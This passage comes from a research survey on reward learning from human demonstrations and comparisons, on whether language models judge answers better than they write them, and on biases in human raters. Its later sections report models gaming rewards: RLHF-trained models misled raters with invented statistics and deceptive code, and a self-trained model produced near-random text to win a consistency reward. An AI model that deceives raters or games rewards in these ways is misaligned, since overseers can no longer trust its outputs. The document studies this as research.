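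That advice may be hard to follow for language models, because nobody can add up the rewards of every possible text. In Zeng and colleagues' form of inverse reinforcement learning, the reward model only has to distinguish demonstrations from the language model's own outputs, which in effect replace the full choice set. This works well while the language model writes worse than the demonstrator. But if it has learned to write C, and the demonstrator's answer is A, the demonstration is the worst item in the set. A has less quality and less polish than C, so the learner would infer that people dislike quality and polish. Freedman and colleagues' worst case has the same structure, although they tested only toy grids and drew most of their choice sets at random.

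### Different explanations for the same data

Even when the learner knows the right choice set, the main difficulty is that the raters' choices don't show whether the raters are right. In the example, raters put both B and C above A, the demonstrator's usual answer. They are wrong about B and right about C. C beats A more often than B does, but that could mean either that C is better or that it has more of whatever sways the raters.

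The table gives three sets of facts that would produce identical data. In all three, the demonstrator cannot write C. The raters' bonus is the amount they add to an answer's quality for features that have no value.

| What is true | Quality of A, B, C | Raters' bonus for A, B, C | Effort of writing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters are wrong about B and right about C | 2, 1, 3 | 0, 2, 1 | 0 |
| Raters are right about both | 2, 3, 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
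| Raters are wrong about both | 2, 1, 1 | 0, 2, 3 | 0 |

Quality and bonus add up to 2, 3 and 4 in every row, so the raters' choices never change. The demonstrator's choices don't change either. In the second row, B is better than A, but the demonstrator subtracts 2 units for the effort of writing it, which leaves A ahead by 1.

More data of the same kind cannot solve this identification problem, because even a million demonstrations and a million comparisons would be equally probable under every row. Yet a developer should train the model toward C under the first two rows and away from it under the third. To choose between the rows, the learner needs an assumption about people or another kind of evidence, such as whether the demonstrator would write B if it took less effort.

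Some conflicts fit none of the rows. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) cites a finding that people don't want autonomous cars to drive as aggressively as they drive themselves. Lack of skill is a poor explanation, because most drivers could presumably drive more gently if they tried. It also isn't obvious that a surface cue makes gentle driving look better than it is. People may want a machine to behave differently than they do.

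### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Robotics researchers have worked on combining demonstrations and comparisons for years, partly because many people struggle to steer a robot arm but can easily say which of two movements they prefer. Palan and colleagues' method, DemPref, uses demonstrations to form a rough first guess about the reward and comparisons to refine it. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) developed the method further in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*.

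DemPref assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as a robot hand's distance from its goal and its height above the table. The learner has to find the weights, w. Its belief in any particular w is proportional to

exp(β_D · w·Φ) × P(choice 1 | w) × P(choice 2 | w) × …

Here Φ is the total of each feature across the demonstrations, and w·Φ is their reward under the weights w. β_D measures how much the learner trusts the demonstrator. Each remaining term is the probability of the person's choice in one comparison. Bıyık and colleagues normally set β_D to 0.02 and the corresponding number for comparisons to 1, so a given difference in reward counts for much less in a demonstration than in a comparison.

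The first term omits the denominator of the full demonstration formula, which sums over everything the person might have done. This helps in the A/B/C example because the learner doesn't count C's absence from the demonstrations against C. But the learner also ignores the alternatives to each demonstration. The demonstrator usually picks A over the more polished B, which should count against polish. Instead, the 27 demonstrations of B raise the learner's estimate of how much polish is worth, and the 73 demonstrations of A, which has no polish, don't lower it.

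Both papers report the same main simulation, in which a program with known weights supplied the demonstrations and answered the comparison questions. After one demonstration and ten comparisons, the learner's estimate was as close to the true weights as after 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a spacecraft-landing task and 20 in a robot-arm task. With the robot arm, three demonstrations gave worse results than one. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of producing good demonstrations in that task, and argue that several poor ones make the learner more confident in the wrong region of possible weights.

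The simulation contained no real conflict between demonstrations and comparisons, because one set of weights generated both. A study with 15 people and a real robot arm came closer to such a conflict. Each participant trained the arm in two ways, with five demonstrations alone and with one demonstration plus 15 comparisons. Participants preferred the arm's behavior after training that included comparisons (p = 0.02). Many had found the arm hard to control, and training on demonstrations alone sometimes gave so much weight to avoiding an obstacle that the arm never reached for the goal.

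Real people can contradict themselves, so some participants' demonstrations and comparisons may have disagreed in this study. It measured how satisfied people were with the trained robots but not how often such disagreements occurred. Participants also judged the trained robots by watching them, much as they had in the comparisons, so if something irrelevant about a movement had pleased them during training, it would probably have pleased them again in the final test.

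When demonstrations and comparisons conflict, DemPref gradually comes to favour the comparisons. The demonstrations' contribution stays the same size while the learner asks more questions, so B would eventually overtake A in the A/B/C example. Bıyık and colleagues prove that starting with demonstrations yields at least as much information as starting with comparisons, because the learner can use the demonstrations to choose better questions. The proof assumes that both kinds of data come from the same reward.

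Palan and colleagues also tested an addition to their method, Iterated Correction, that addresses the choice-set problem more directly. The person ranks their own demonstration against two new options, and whichever ranks first takes the demonstration's place in the next round. When the first demonstration in the landing task was poor, the learner learned as much from ten of these questions as from about 20 ordinary ones. The gain was smaller when the first demonstration was good.

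This procedure gives the demonstrator who couldn't write C a chance to choose it. Someone who cares only about quality would rank C above A, and the learner would find out that C's absence from the demonstrations was not a rejection. The procedure doesn't help with B if the same person becomes swayed by polish when reading finished answers. Palan and colleagues tested Iterated Correction only in simulation, not in their study with people.

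### Fitting both kinds of data at once

*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (2024) replaces the usual sequence of demonstrations and then comparisons with a single objective:

maximise α · L₁(r) + L₂(r).

L₁ is the log probability that a model trained to pursue reward r would produce the demonstrations. L₂ is the log probability that raters with reward r would make the observed choices, and α sets the weight on demonstrations. The argument for the method is that both kinds of data reflect what people want, so an estimate based on both is likely to be more accurate than one based on comparisons alone.

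This argument is sound if demonstrations and comparisons are two noisy measurements of the same thing. If one is biased, the joint estimate falls between a good answer and a bad one. In the paper's worked example with two possible actions, the joint method gives one action a probability of 56/110, a weighted average of what the two datasets imply. With equal amounts of A-versus-B data, setting α to 1 produces the tie from the start of this section, and setting it to 3 produces A's lead of 0.47.

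The method beat standard RLHF by wide margins, but its tests left little room for demonstrations and comparisons to disagree. In simulated robot control, one true reward generated all the data. The language-model test used Anthropic's public dataset of human choices between chatbot answers, and one reward model both selected the demonstrations and later scored the trained models. The demonstrations were therefore good by the standard used for scoring, whereas a real demonstrator may not share the raters' standard.

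Combining training objectives can also cause problems when the demonstrations and comparisons agree. An earlier method, adversarial imitation learning with preferences (AILP), trains one reward model both to distinguish demonstrations from the agent's behaviour and to predict comparisons. According to *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025), these two objectives may conflict.

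Results in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* are consistent with that. When comparisons replaced half of AILP's demonstrations, its best score fell in three of four simulated tasks. In a cliff-walking task, for example, the score fell from 554 to −172. Having fewer demonstrations may explain part of the drop.

The same paper introduces LEOPARD, which turns all feedback into rankings. A comparison ranks one output above another. A successful demonstration ranks above everything the agent has done, and a failed one, which shows what to avoid, ranks below it. People can also rank the demonstrations among themselves. For each item i that ranks above something else, the learner uses the probability

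exp(β·r(i)) / [exp(β·r(i)) + Σ exp(β·r(k))], with the sum over every item k ranked below i.

The learner looks for the reward that maximises the product of these probabilities, with a small penalty for rewards that change sharply from one moment to the next. The sum covers only behaviour the learner has seen, so nobody has to list everything a demonstrator might have done.

The table shows average final scores over 16 runs, with higher scores better. For the two older methods, it shows the scores from the best of several settings.

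| Method and feedback | Half Cheetah | Cliff Walking | Lunar Lander | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, comparisons only | 4,960 | −252 | −163 | 1,510 |
| LEOPARD, successful demonstrations only | 5,020 | 580 | −34 | 3,000 |
| LEOPARD, half of each | 5,650 | 670 | −140 | 2,630 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, then comparisons | 1,540 | 1 | −1,720 | −766 |
| AILP, half of each | 25 | −172 | −684 | 150 |

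LEOPARD easily beat the older methods at learning from demonstrations and comparisons together, including the usual method of using demonstrations first and comparisons second. The benefit of mixing the two is less clear, since the mixture beat either source alone in two tasks but demonstrations alone did best in the other two. Replacing some successful demonstrations with failed ones raised the cliff-walking score from 580 to 883 but lowered the scores in the other three tasks.

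These data contained no deliberate conflict between demonstrations and comparisons. The demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, and a program made the comparisons using the same reward, with some random error. Cliff Walking was a partial exception because its comparisons used a modified reward that gave credit for getting closer to the goal. The demonstrators were also good at their tasks, so it was reasonable to rank their behaviour above the learner's.

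That rule would do harm in the A/B/C example. Once the model has produced C, LEOPARD ranks the demonstrator's A above it, although raters correctly prefer C. With one demonstration favoring A and one comparison favoring C, the learner again fits the data best by giving A and C equal rewards.

### Keeping both rewards in play

All these methods fit one reward to all the data, or form a belief that narrows toward one. When the sources conflict, a learner can become very sure of a false conclusion. With 100 demonstrations and 100 comparisons of A and B, the estimated difference in reward is zero, with a standard error of about 0.14. A learner with no prior opinion would be about 95% sure that the two rewards differ by less than 0.28. The true difference is 1, but the pooled data are about 27 billion times less probable under that difference than under a difference of zero.

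A tie also fits the data poorly, but rescaling the learner's beliefs to add up to one hides this. More data with the same split only make the learner more certain. Krasheninnikov and colleagues wanted a learner that becomes less certain when its sources conflict, so that it can act cautiously and ask for more information. They assumed that each source had already produced a reward, expressed as weights on known features, and asked what range of rewards the learner should then consider possible.

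They set out four properties that this range of rewards should have. If either source might be wrong about any single feature, the range should include every reward that takes each feature's weight from one source or the other. It should also include trade-offs between those of the two sources. Where both sources' rewards lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the range should too, since otherwise the learner would be too unsure to do anything useful. Where they lead to different behaviours, each should come up about equally often, so that neither source dominates just because its numbers are larger.

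Their example of a trade-off is an assistant that books flights for Alice. It can choose a nine-hour flight for $1, a five-hour flight for $2, a two-hour flight for $6 or a one-hour flight for $9. Alice has asked for the shortest flight, which the assistant translates into a reward in which each hour saved is worth $9. Her past bookings suggest she values an hour at about 11 cents. The assistant would book the $9 flight under the first reward and the $1 flight under the second.

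Alice's true preference may lie in between. The $2 flight is best for her if she values an hour at between 25 cents and $1.33, and the $6 flight is best if she values it at between $1.33 and $3. Krasheninnikov and colleagues conclude that the assistant should treat all four flights as possible and check with Alice before booking.

Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD) mixes the behaviours that the two rewards produce instead of averaging the rewards. It draws a random share, say 30%, and simulates a batch of behaviour in which that share comes from an agent pursuing the first reward and the rest from an agent pursuing the second. It then applies inverse reinforcement learning to the whole batch, as if one person had produced it, to get a single reward. Repeating this many times with different shares gives a range of rewards.

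Every reward in this range leads to behaviour that is, on average, a mixture of what the two original rewards would produce, so acting on any of them does at least as well under the true reward as acting on the worse of the two originals. If both originals produce the same behaviour in some respect, every reward in the range does too.

This last property would be useful in the A/B/C example. Suppose a learner has correctly inferred that the demonstrator wants quality and that the raters want quality plus polish. The two rewards disagree about A and B, but both rank C first, so a model that can write C faces no conflict. The conflict returns if the model also learns to write an answer with a quality of 1 and a polish of 5, which the raters' reward ranks above C. A learner that has misinterpreted C's absence will infer the wrong reward for the demonstrator, so it may never infer that the two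 sources agree on C.

MIRD doesn't cover the trade-offs between two rewards that conflict on more than one feature, and the results can be odd. In one simulated batch, Alice books the $1 flight five times, the $9 flight five times and nothing in between. No reward that penalises both cost and travel time explains this well, because it would favour one of the compromise flights or one end of the list. The best explanation is a reward that increases with both spending and travel time, since dollars and hours add up to 10 for the two extreme flights but only 7 and 8 for the others. Such a reward does limited harm among these four flights, but an assistant with that reward would book a nine-hour flight for $9 if one became available.

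A variant of the method, MIRD-IF, reduces this problem by also simulating agents whose weights combine the two sources. One such agent weights a dollar and an hour equally and chooses the $2 flight. In exchange, MIRD-IF guarantees agreement only when all these combined rewards lead to the same behaviour. None of the seven methods that Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared had all four properties in full.

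They tested the methods in a toy kitchen, where an agent could turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast. No step could be reversed, and the agent avoided steps that would rule out something it might later turn out to want. In one test, one reward favoured toast and the other favoured cake by a smaller amount. The sensible plan was to make dough and stop, but an agent that added the two rewards always went on to make toast. The larger reward determined the outcome least often under MIRD and MIRD-IF, although these methods sometimes led the agent to do nothing.

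Another test showed that caution and usefulness can require opposite behaviour. One reward strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both mildly favoured pasta. With MIRD the agent made dough, which ruled out pasta, because neither reward alone would have led to pasta. With MIRD-IF it kept the flour, in case both strong preferences were mistaken. Krasheninnikov and colleagues count each result as a success by one of their criteria and a failure by another.

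MIRD is a long way from use in language models. It needs rewards that are weighted sums of known features and a world small enough to list every state, and each reward in the range takes a full run of inverse reinforcement learning. Its designers also never tested it with a learner that asks questions, which was one of their main reasons for preserving uncertainty. MIRD can also fail when both sources share a mistake. If demonstrators and raters both favour a confident tone, every reward it produces will lead to confident answers, and the learner will have no reason to ask whether people really want them.

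## Experiments on models: do they judge better than they generate?

Judging and producing are easier to compare in language models than in people. A researcher can score a model on answering thousands of questions with known answers, and on marking proposed answers to the same questions. The results also matter because models now do much of the rating, as GPT-4o did in several of Swamy and colleagues' tests.

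These experiments are only indirect evidence about human raters. A model may recognise a good answer for different reasons than a person would, and different errors may fool it. The tests also need answer keys, so most of them cover facts, puzzles and mathematics, while the case for comparisons is mostly about tasks where quality is a matter of taste.

### Turning judgements into better answers

Accuracy at judging is hard to compare with accuracy at answering, because a model that guesses will be right about half the time when marking answers as right or wrong, but almost never when writing one itself. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, avoided this problem by measuring how much a model's judgements improve its own answers.

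The OpenAI team trained each model to answer questions, to estimate whether an answer has a flaw, and to write critiques that describe a flaw. The score for generating was the average quality of one answer. To score discriminating, they drew two answers and kept the one that the model rated less likely to be flawed. To score critiquing, they had the model criticise both answers and kept the one with the less serious valid criticism. All three scores therefore measure the quality of an answer. Because both answers are to the same question, a model gets no credit for noticing which questions are hard.

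The main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting, and people judged the results. The four other tasks, which a program could mark, were adding two six-digit numbers, finding values that make a logical formula true, putting words in alphabetical order, and answering reading-comprehension questions. Choosing between two answers consistently beat taking a single one, except where the models couldn't do the task at all.

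This is weaker evidence for the generation–evaluation asymmetry than it may seem, because selection can help even when a judge is no better at judging than at answering. The summaries raise a further problem because people both taught the models what counts as a flaw and scored the answers, so a model that had learned people's blind spots would get credit for them. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that their labelers sometimes missed flaws, and suggest that a model might recognise the writing style of a labeler whose answers tend to be poor and mark an answer down without finding anything wrong with it.

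On summaries and logical formulas, the models discriminated better than they critiqued, which suggests that they could sometimes detect a bad answer without being able to point out the flaw. On addition and reading comprehension, they critiqued better. The test favored critiquing because a person or program checked each critique, so a lucky guess at a flaw counted as much as a confident one. The gap on summaries was about the same in larger models. This gap matters because Leike hopes AI assistance will help people judge hard tasks, and an assistant that can't explain a flaw is of little use.

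Saunders and colleagues also warn that evaluation isn't always easier than generation. Someone judging a plan for solving climate change may need answers to complex economic questions, and judging those answers may require predictions about the effects of climate change. Breaking the judgement into parts doesn't necessarily make any part easier.

### Learning to recognise a fact before recalling it

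Davidson and colleagues measured judging more directly, by asking models to check answers that someone else supplied. They used 150 invented facts, such as that the drug Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari, so that no model could have learned them earlier. They trained models on ten rewordings of each fact, but never on the test questions. Some test questions asked a model to name an answer, and others asked whether a proposed answer was correct. Each checking question came in two forms, "is this correct?" and "is this incorrect?", so that a model couldn't do well just by agreeing.

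The experiment covered four families of open models (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2), with one model of three or four billion parameters and one of 11 to 14 billion from each. In all of them, checking improved before generating did. At some points in training, a model could check facts well above chance while almost never producing them. The gap usually closed with more training, although it never fully closed for the smaller Phi-4 model. The usual measure of training progress, how well a model predicts the training sentences, did not show when the gap opened or closed.

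The models may have learned something quite shallow at that early stage. The team tested whether they would reject false statements by pairing an invented drug with a real disease, asking for example whether Hoibalbali cures malaria. A model could answer correctly just because the two names had never appeared together in its training data. A harder test would be whether it could tell the right cure from another invented one that had appeared in similar sentences.

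The team then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences from Wikipedia. The models quickly lost much of their ability to produce the invented facts. Their ability to check those facts declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in larger models and in those that had trained on the facts for longer. A model can therefore be a useful judge of facts that it once learned but can no longer recall.

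Finally, the team took models that had learned the original answers and trained them on the same sentences with new answers. When asked an open question, the models gave the new answer instead of the old one. When asked to check an answer, they accepted the new one but still accepted the old one too. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. The simple explanation is that the models never saw a statement that the old answer was now false.

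Here the usual gap is reversed, because the model writes the right answer but still approves the wrong one. If such a model had to choose between an old answer and a new one, it might not clearly favor either, and length or tone could determine its choice. The experiment tested only single statements, so it doesn't measure how often that would happen.

### Facts in commercial models

Davidson and colleagues also tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models. They didn't know what data these models were trained on, so they chose three kinds of facts that people write about in very different amounts: closing share prices of large American companies, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither produce nor check facts with little coverage. With more coverage, they could check facts that they couldn't reliably produce, and with the most coverage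 they could do both.

Basketball games from around 2013 fall in the middle range. GPT 5.4, with little time to reason, gave the right score 50% of the time, accepted right scores 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time. Suppose two people disagree about a score and one of them is right. If the model checks each claim separately, it will accept only the right one about 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2% of the time. Otherwise it accepts both or neither, and if a coin toss settles those cases, the right claim wins 84% of the time.

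A rater who recalled half the scores and guessed the rest would do worse, picking the right claim 75% of the time. The difference suggests that the model recognises some scores it can't recall, though each of the three measurements has a margin of error of five to seven percentage points.

A judge can be better than the generator and still make many mistakes. GPT 5.4 accepted about one in eight wrong scores. On share prices, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors coincided more than twice as often as they would by chance. A second model is therefore a less independent check than it appears. More reasoning didn't improve overall accuracy at checking, and it made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both right and wrong statements.

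The commercial models also showed traces of the multi-verse state. Davidson and colleagues asked them about the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs whose positions keep changing. The models were worse at rejecting a song that held the same position in a nearby week than at rejecting a random song from the top ten, and they did worst when the song came from the week just before or after.

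### Why another study found no gap for facts

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, seem to contradict these results. They defined the generation–verification gap as the accuracy a model gains by filtering its own answers:

gap = accuracy of the answers the model keeps − accuracy of all its answers.

For each question, a model wrote 128 answers and scored each one, and the researchers discarded those with low scores. On grade-school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of most medium and large models by a few percentage points. Qwen-1.5 7B, for example, rose from 53% to about 61%. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the models' accuracy ranged from 6% to 46%, and none gained a full percentage point. Song and colleagues had expected this because they reasoned that a model can answer a factual question only if it has learned the fact, and that checking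 adds little.

The two studies measured different abilities. If a model always gives the same answer to each of ten questions, and four of those answers are right, even a perfect judge couldn't improve its score by filtering, because no question has both a right and a wrong answer. If someone else supplied one right and one wrong answer to each question, the same judge would choose correctly all ten times. A model's own errors are also likely to be the hardest for it to detect, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied wrong answers from outside the model.

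Davidson and colleagues also suggest that the gap had already closed because the models had seen the facts in Natural Questions often enough. This can't fully explain the result, because a model that gets most of the questions wrong hasn't finished learning the answers. But it could be partly true if the models had learned most of the facts either very well or hardly at all.

The method of checking may matter too. On Natural Questions, Song and colleagues used only the probability that a model gave to the word "Correct", without letting it reason first. The same method was unreliable in mathematics, where it lowered the accuracy of Qwen-1.5 14B by 5.6 points, while asking the model to reason and then give a score raised it by 1.7 points. Davidson and colleagues let their models reason before judging, and used models already trained to follow instructions. Neither team ran a direct test, which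 would give the same models both kinds of task on the same questions.

Complexity theory can show that a task is easy to check in principle, but a particular judge may still be unable to check it. In Song and colleagues' Sudoku experiments, most models gained nothing from checking their own solutions, even though the puzzles were only four squares by four. Only a few of the largest models improved. One of them, Qwen-2 72B, went from 9% right to 26%.

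### The generative AI paradox

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed that models learn to generate more easily than they learn to understand, whereas generating is usually harder for people. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tasks from 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions. The models wrote a response in one version of the tasks and picked the correct response from a list in the other. On ten of the datasets, at least one of the two models did better than people at writing but worse at picking.

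This claim compares models with people, so it doesn't imply that models judge worse than they generate. For example, a person might score 80% at writing and 95% at picking, while a model scores 90% and 92%. The model would fit the paradox because it writes better than the person but picks worse, yet it would still pick more accurately than it writes. The writing and picking scores also measure different things, because any acceptable written response counted as a success, but only one of the listed responses counted as a correct pick.

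More troubling evidence suggests that models can be fragile judges. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article every time when the wrong options were plainly off topic. When the errors were subtle, its accuracy fell to 19%, while people's accuracy stayed high. West and colleagues also found that models could write a fluent passage and then fail to answer questions about it correctly. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story in which three friends spent years sketching designs for a house, then answered that they had sketched only one.

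*The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2024) compared how well models answer questions and how well they judge answers, using the same 905 trivia questions for both. Each of three models answered the questions, then judged the answers of the other two and of a weaker model, Vicuna-13b, without seeing an answer key. The paper concluded that models tend to be worse at judging than at answering, with PaLM-2 as an exception. The last column below adds, as a baseline, the approximate score of a judge that called every answer correct.

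| Judge | Own answers right | Judgements right | Judgements right if it accepted everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88% | 80% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 62% | 67% |
| PaLM-2 | 66% | 70% | 71% |

PaLM-2 accepted nearly every answer and would have judged about as well by accepting all of them, so its seemingly better performance at judging than at answering doesn't clearly show skill. On questions it had answered correctly itself, it rejected only 16% of other models' wrong answers. GPT-4 rejected 80% in the same situation and was the only one of the three judges with clear skill.

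Most of the shortfall in judging came from Vicuna's answers. GPT-4 judged the other two models' answers about as accurately as it answered the questions itself, but judged only 64% of Vicuna's correctly. Vicuna often made up extra questions alongside its answer, so it may sometimes have been unclear what GPT-4 was supposed to judge.

Oh and colleagues treat it as a sign of unreliable judging when a model approves a right answer to a question it got wrong. GPT-4 did so in 35 of 45 cases. But a model would also do this if it could recognize a right answer that it couldn't produce, which is what a developer would want from a rater who can't write the best answer. The troubling cases are the ones where a model answers correctly and then approves a different, wrong answer. PaLM-2 accepted nearly everything, so its approval of a right answer is little evidence of recognition.

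### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Later work on mathematics suggests that models, at least strong ones, judge better than they generate. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions to recent olympiad problems. Mathematicians judged whether each of the 1,860 steps was correct, and each model then judged its own steps. On nearly every problem, a model judged a larger share of its steps correctly than it had written correctly.

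That comparison is a weak test. A judge that approved every step would agree with the mathematicians as often as the steps were right, so its two scores would be equal. To score higher as a judge, a model only has to reject more wrong steps than right ones. A stricter measure weights accuracy on right steps and accuracy on wrong steps equally, so approving everything scores 50%. On the steps from all three models, GPT-5 scored 87%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 83% and Claude Sonnet 4 71%. The older GPT-4.1 scored only 56%.

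Weak judges consistently failed by approving almost everything. The ranking of judges roughly followed their ability to solve hard problems, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a judge may need some minimum ability to solve problems before it can check solutions. A model could therefore judge better than it writes and still need to write fairly well to judge at all. Stronger models also made errors that were harder to catch. All three judges found Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes the easiest to spot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at spotting its own.

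Other studies show that the two abilities can develop separately. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (February 2026) reports that training a model only to solve problems barely improved its checking and sometimes made it worse. Training on checking produced strong judges that also needed fewer words to solve a problem. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), models learned to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start, without learning to produce them. This counts against the explanation that separate reward models do better than direct training on preferences because a directly trained model must learn to write good answers before it can recognise them.

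Some cases still resemble the paradox. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025) describes models that wrote the correct answer to a Japanese riddle while reasoning, then gave a different final answer. Some of these may be real failures of judgement, but the study counted every case where the right word appeared in the reasoning, even if the model mentioned it only in passing.

### Training a model on its own judgements

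A judge good enough to choose between a model's current answers may not be good enough after the model trains on the judge's choices. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the gain from self-checking almost vanished after two or three rounds of training. The models also produced a narrower range of answers, probably because they had settled on wrong answers to some questions.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) went much further. Their model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem, and training rewarded those with the most common final answer. This is a crude form of judgement, but a model's most common answer is right more often than one of its answers picked at random. On two sets of training problems, the model improved about as much as one trained on the true answers. On a third, harder set, it kept pace at first but got sharply worse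 after 400 to 600 training steps.

The reward kept rising as the accuracy fell, because the model had learned to write nearly random text and then give the same final answer to almost every problem. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is a perfect solution to the task they had set, since the reward depended only on whether the model's answers agreed with each other. They recommend stopping the training early, when accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers begins to fall, but a developer who trains on matters of taste has no such set.

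## Experiments on human raters: what sways a comparison

A rater who prefers the longer or more confident of two answers may be reacting to its length or confidence, or to better content that tends to come with them. Researchers can try to separate these causes by changing one feature of an answer, keeping the rest as similar as they can, and checking whether people's judgements change. Such experiments can show when raters make mistakes, but they are weaker evidence about demonstrations, because the people in them mostly judged answers without writing any.

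### A confident tone hides factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. They varied the tone by adding a hidden instruction to some prompts, telling the model to sound authoritative and persuasive, to sound cautious and unsure, to use technical language, or to write as if for a child. The other prompts had no instruction about style. One group of crowdworkers scored the 1,500 outputs for quality, and a second group marked errors. A third group rated how assertive and complex the outputs were, and their ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked.

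An instruction to sound confident might also change how many errors a model really makes, so the three researchers checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves. The table shows how often each group found a factual error, excluding outputs in which the model refused to answer.

| Style | Crowdworkers found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
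| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers reported fewer errors than the researchers in every style, and tone also reversed their ranking of cautious and assertive answers. They marked cautious answers as wrong about three times as often as assertive ones, while the researchers found errors in assertive answers about twice as often as in cautious ones. The cautious answers may have been more accurate because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims.

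The researchers checked only about 60 outputs in each style, so their figures are rough, and part of the difference between 12.5% and 24.6% could be chance. They also knew what they were looking for. The crowdworkers' figures come from several times as many outputs. Complex language had no clear effect on how many factual errors crowdworkers reported, so not every impressive style hides mistakes.

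The crowdworkers had little reason to take the time to check facts. They could use Google or Wikipedia, but they earned 60 pence for checking each pair of outputs for several kinds of error. Their median pay was more than £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair.

First impressions may also have spread from one judgement to another. In an earlier experiment with 900 outputs, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer to a different question. The raters rightly marked it as irrelevant, but also as less factual and more self-contradictory, although neither judgement depends on the question. Refusals to answer lowered quality scores the most, and factual errors lowered them much less.

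These raters scored each output from 1 to 5 instead of choosing the better one, so the experiments are indirect evidence about comparisons. Assertiveness and quality scores were strongly correlated (0.68), but good answers may also deserve to sound confident. The reversal in the table is stronger evidence that surface cues sway raters. It also suggests how demonstrations and comparisons could imply different rewards. A careful demonstrator who is unsure of a fact will probably write cautiously, and a rater may take the caution as a sign of error.

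### Raters become less accurate after training

A rater's accuracy also depends on which outputs they see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a model's outputs before and after RLHF, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, the model wrote code to solve an algorithmic problem.

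The team hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, to judge the reading answers, and ten students with Python experience to judge the programs. The readers had three minutes per answer, although the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and would take most people more than ten minutes to read. The programmers had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and the team didn't tell them whether the model had produced an output before or after RLHF.

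For the reading task, the team tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers. For programming, the reward depended on whether the code passed the problem's two easiest tests. The team chose this to imitate the student raters, who typically wrote only two or three simple tests.

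| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in points | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Raters approved more outputs after training in all three cases, but the share of correct outputs barely changed. On the reading task with the task-specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

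The raters were still careful. The programmers spent slightly longer on each program after the model was trained (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the trained model's arguments for wrong answers contradicted themselves less often and used invented evidence that raters found more convincing, including made-up statistics. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test a rater wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first one.

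Raters can become less accurate in this way without changing how they judge, because training makes the outputs they approve more common, including the wrong ones. If training made every program that raters would approve twice as likely, relative to those they would reject, the share of wrong programs they approve would rise from 29.6% to about 46%, close to the 47.9% that Wen and colleagues measured. A developer who tests raters only on outputs from before training will therefore overestimate how accurate they will be afterwards.

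As a check, the team also rewarded models for being correct rather than seeming correct. Those models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

#### Criticism of the reading experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that much of this effect may come from mistakes in the setup. They read the code and found that it cut each passage to 482 tokens during training, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o estimated that 86% to 89% of the questions couldn't be answered from the remaining text. The reward models weren't given the passage, so they had no good way to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

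Under these conditions, arguing more persuasively was almost the only way the model could raise its reward. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, the resulting models chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time. The critics then gave the full passages to both the model and the reward model, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and asked the model to reason before answering. The model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model's had stayed near 50%.

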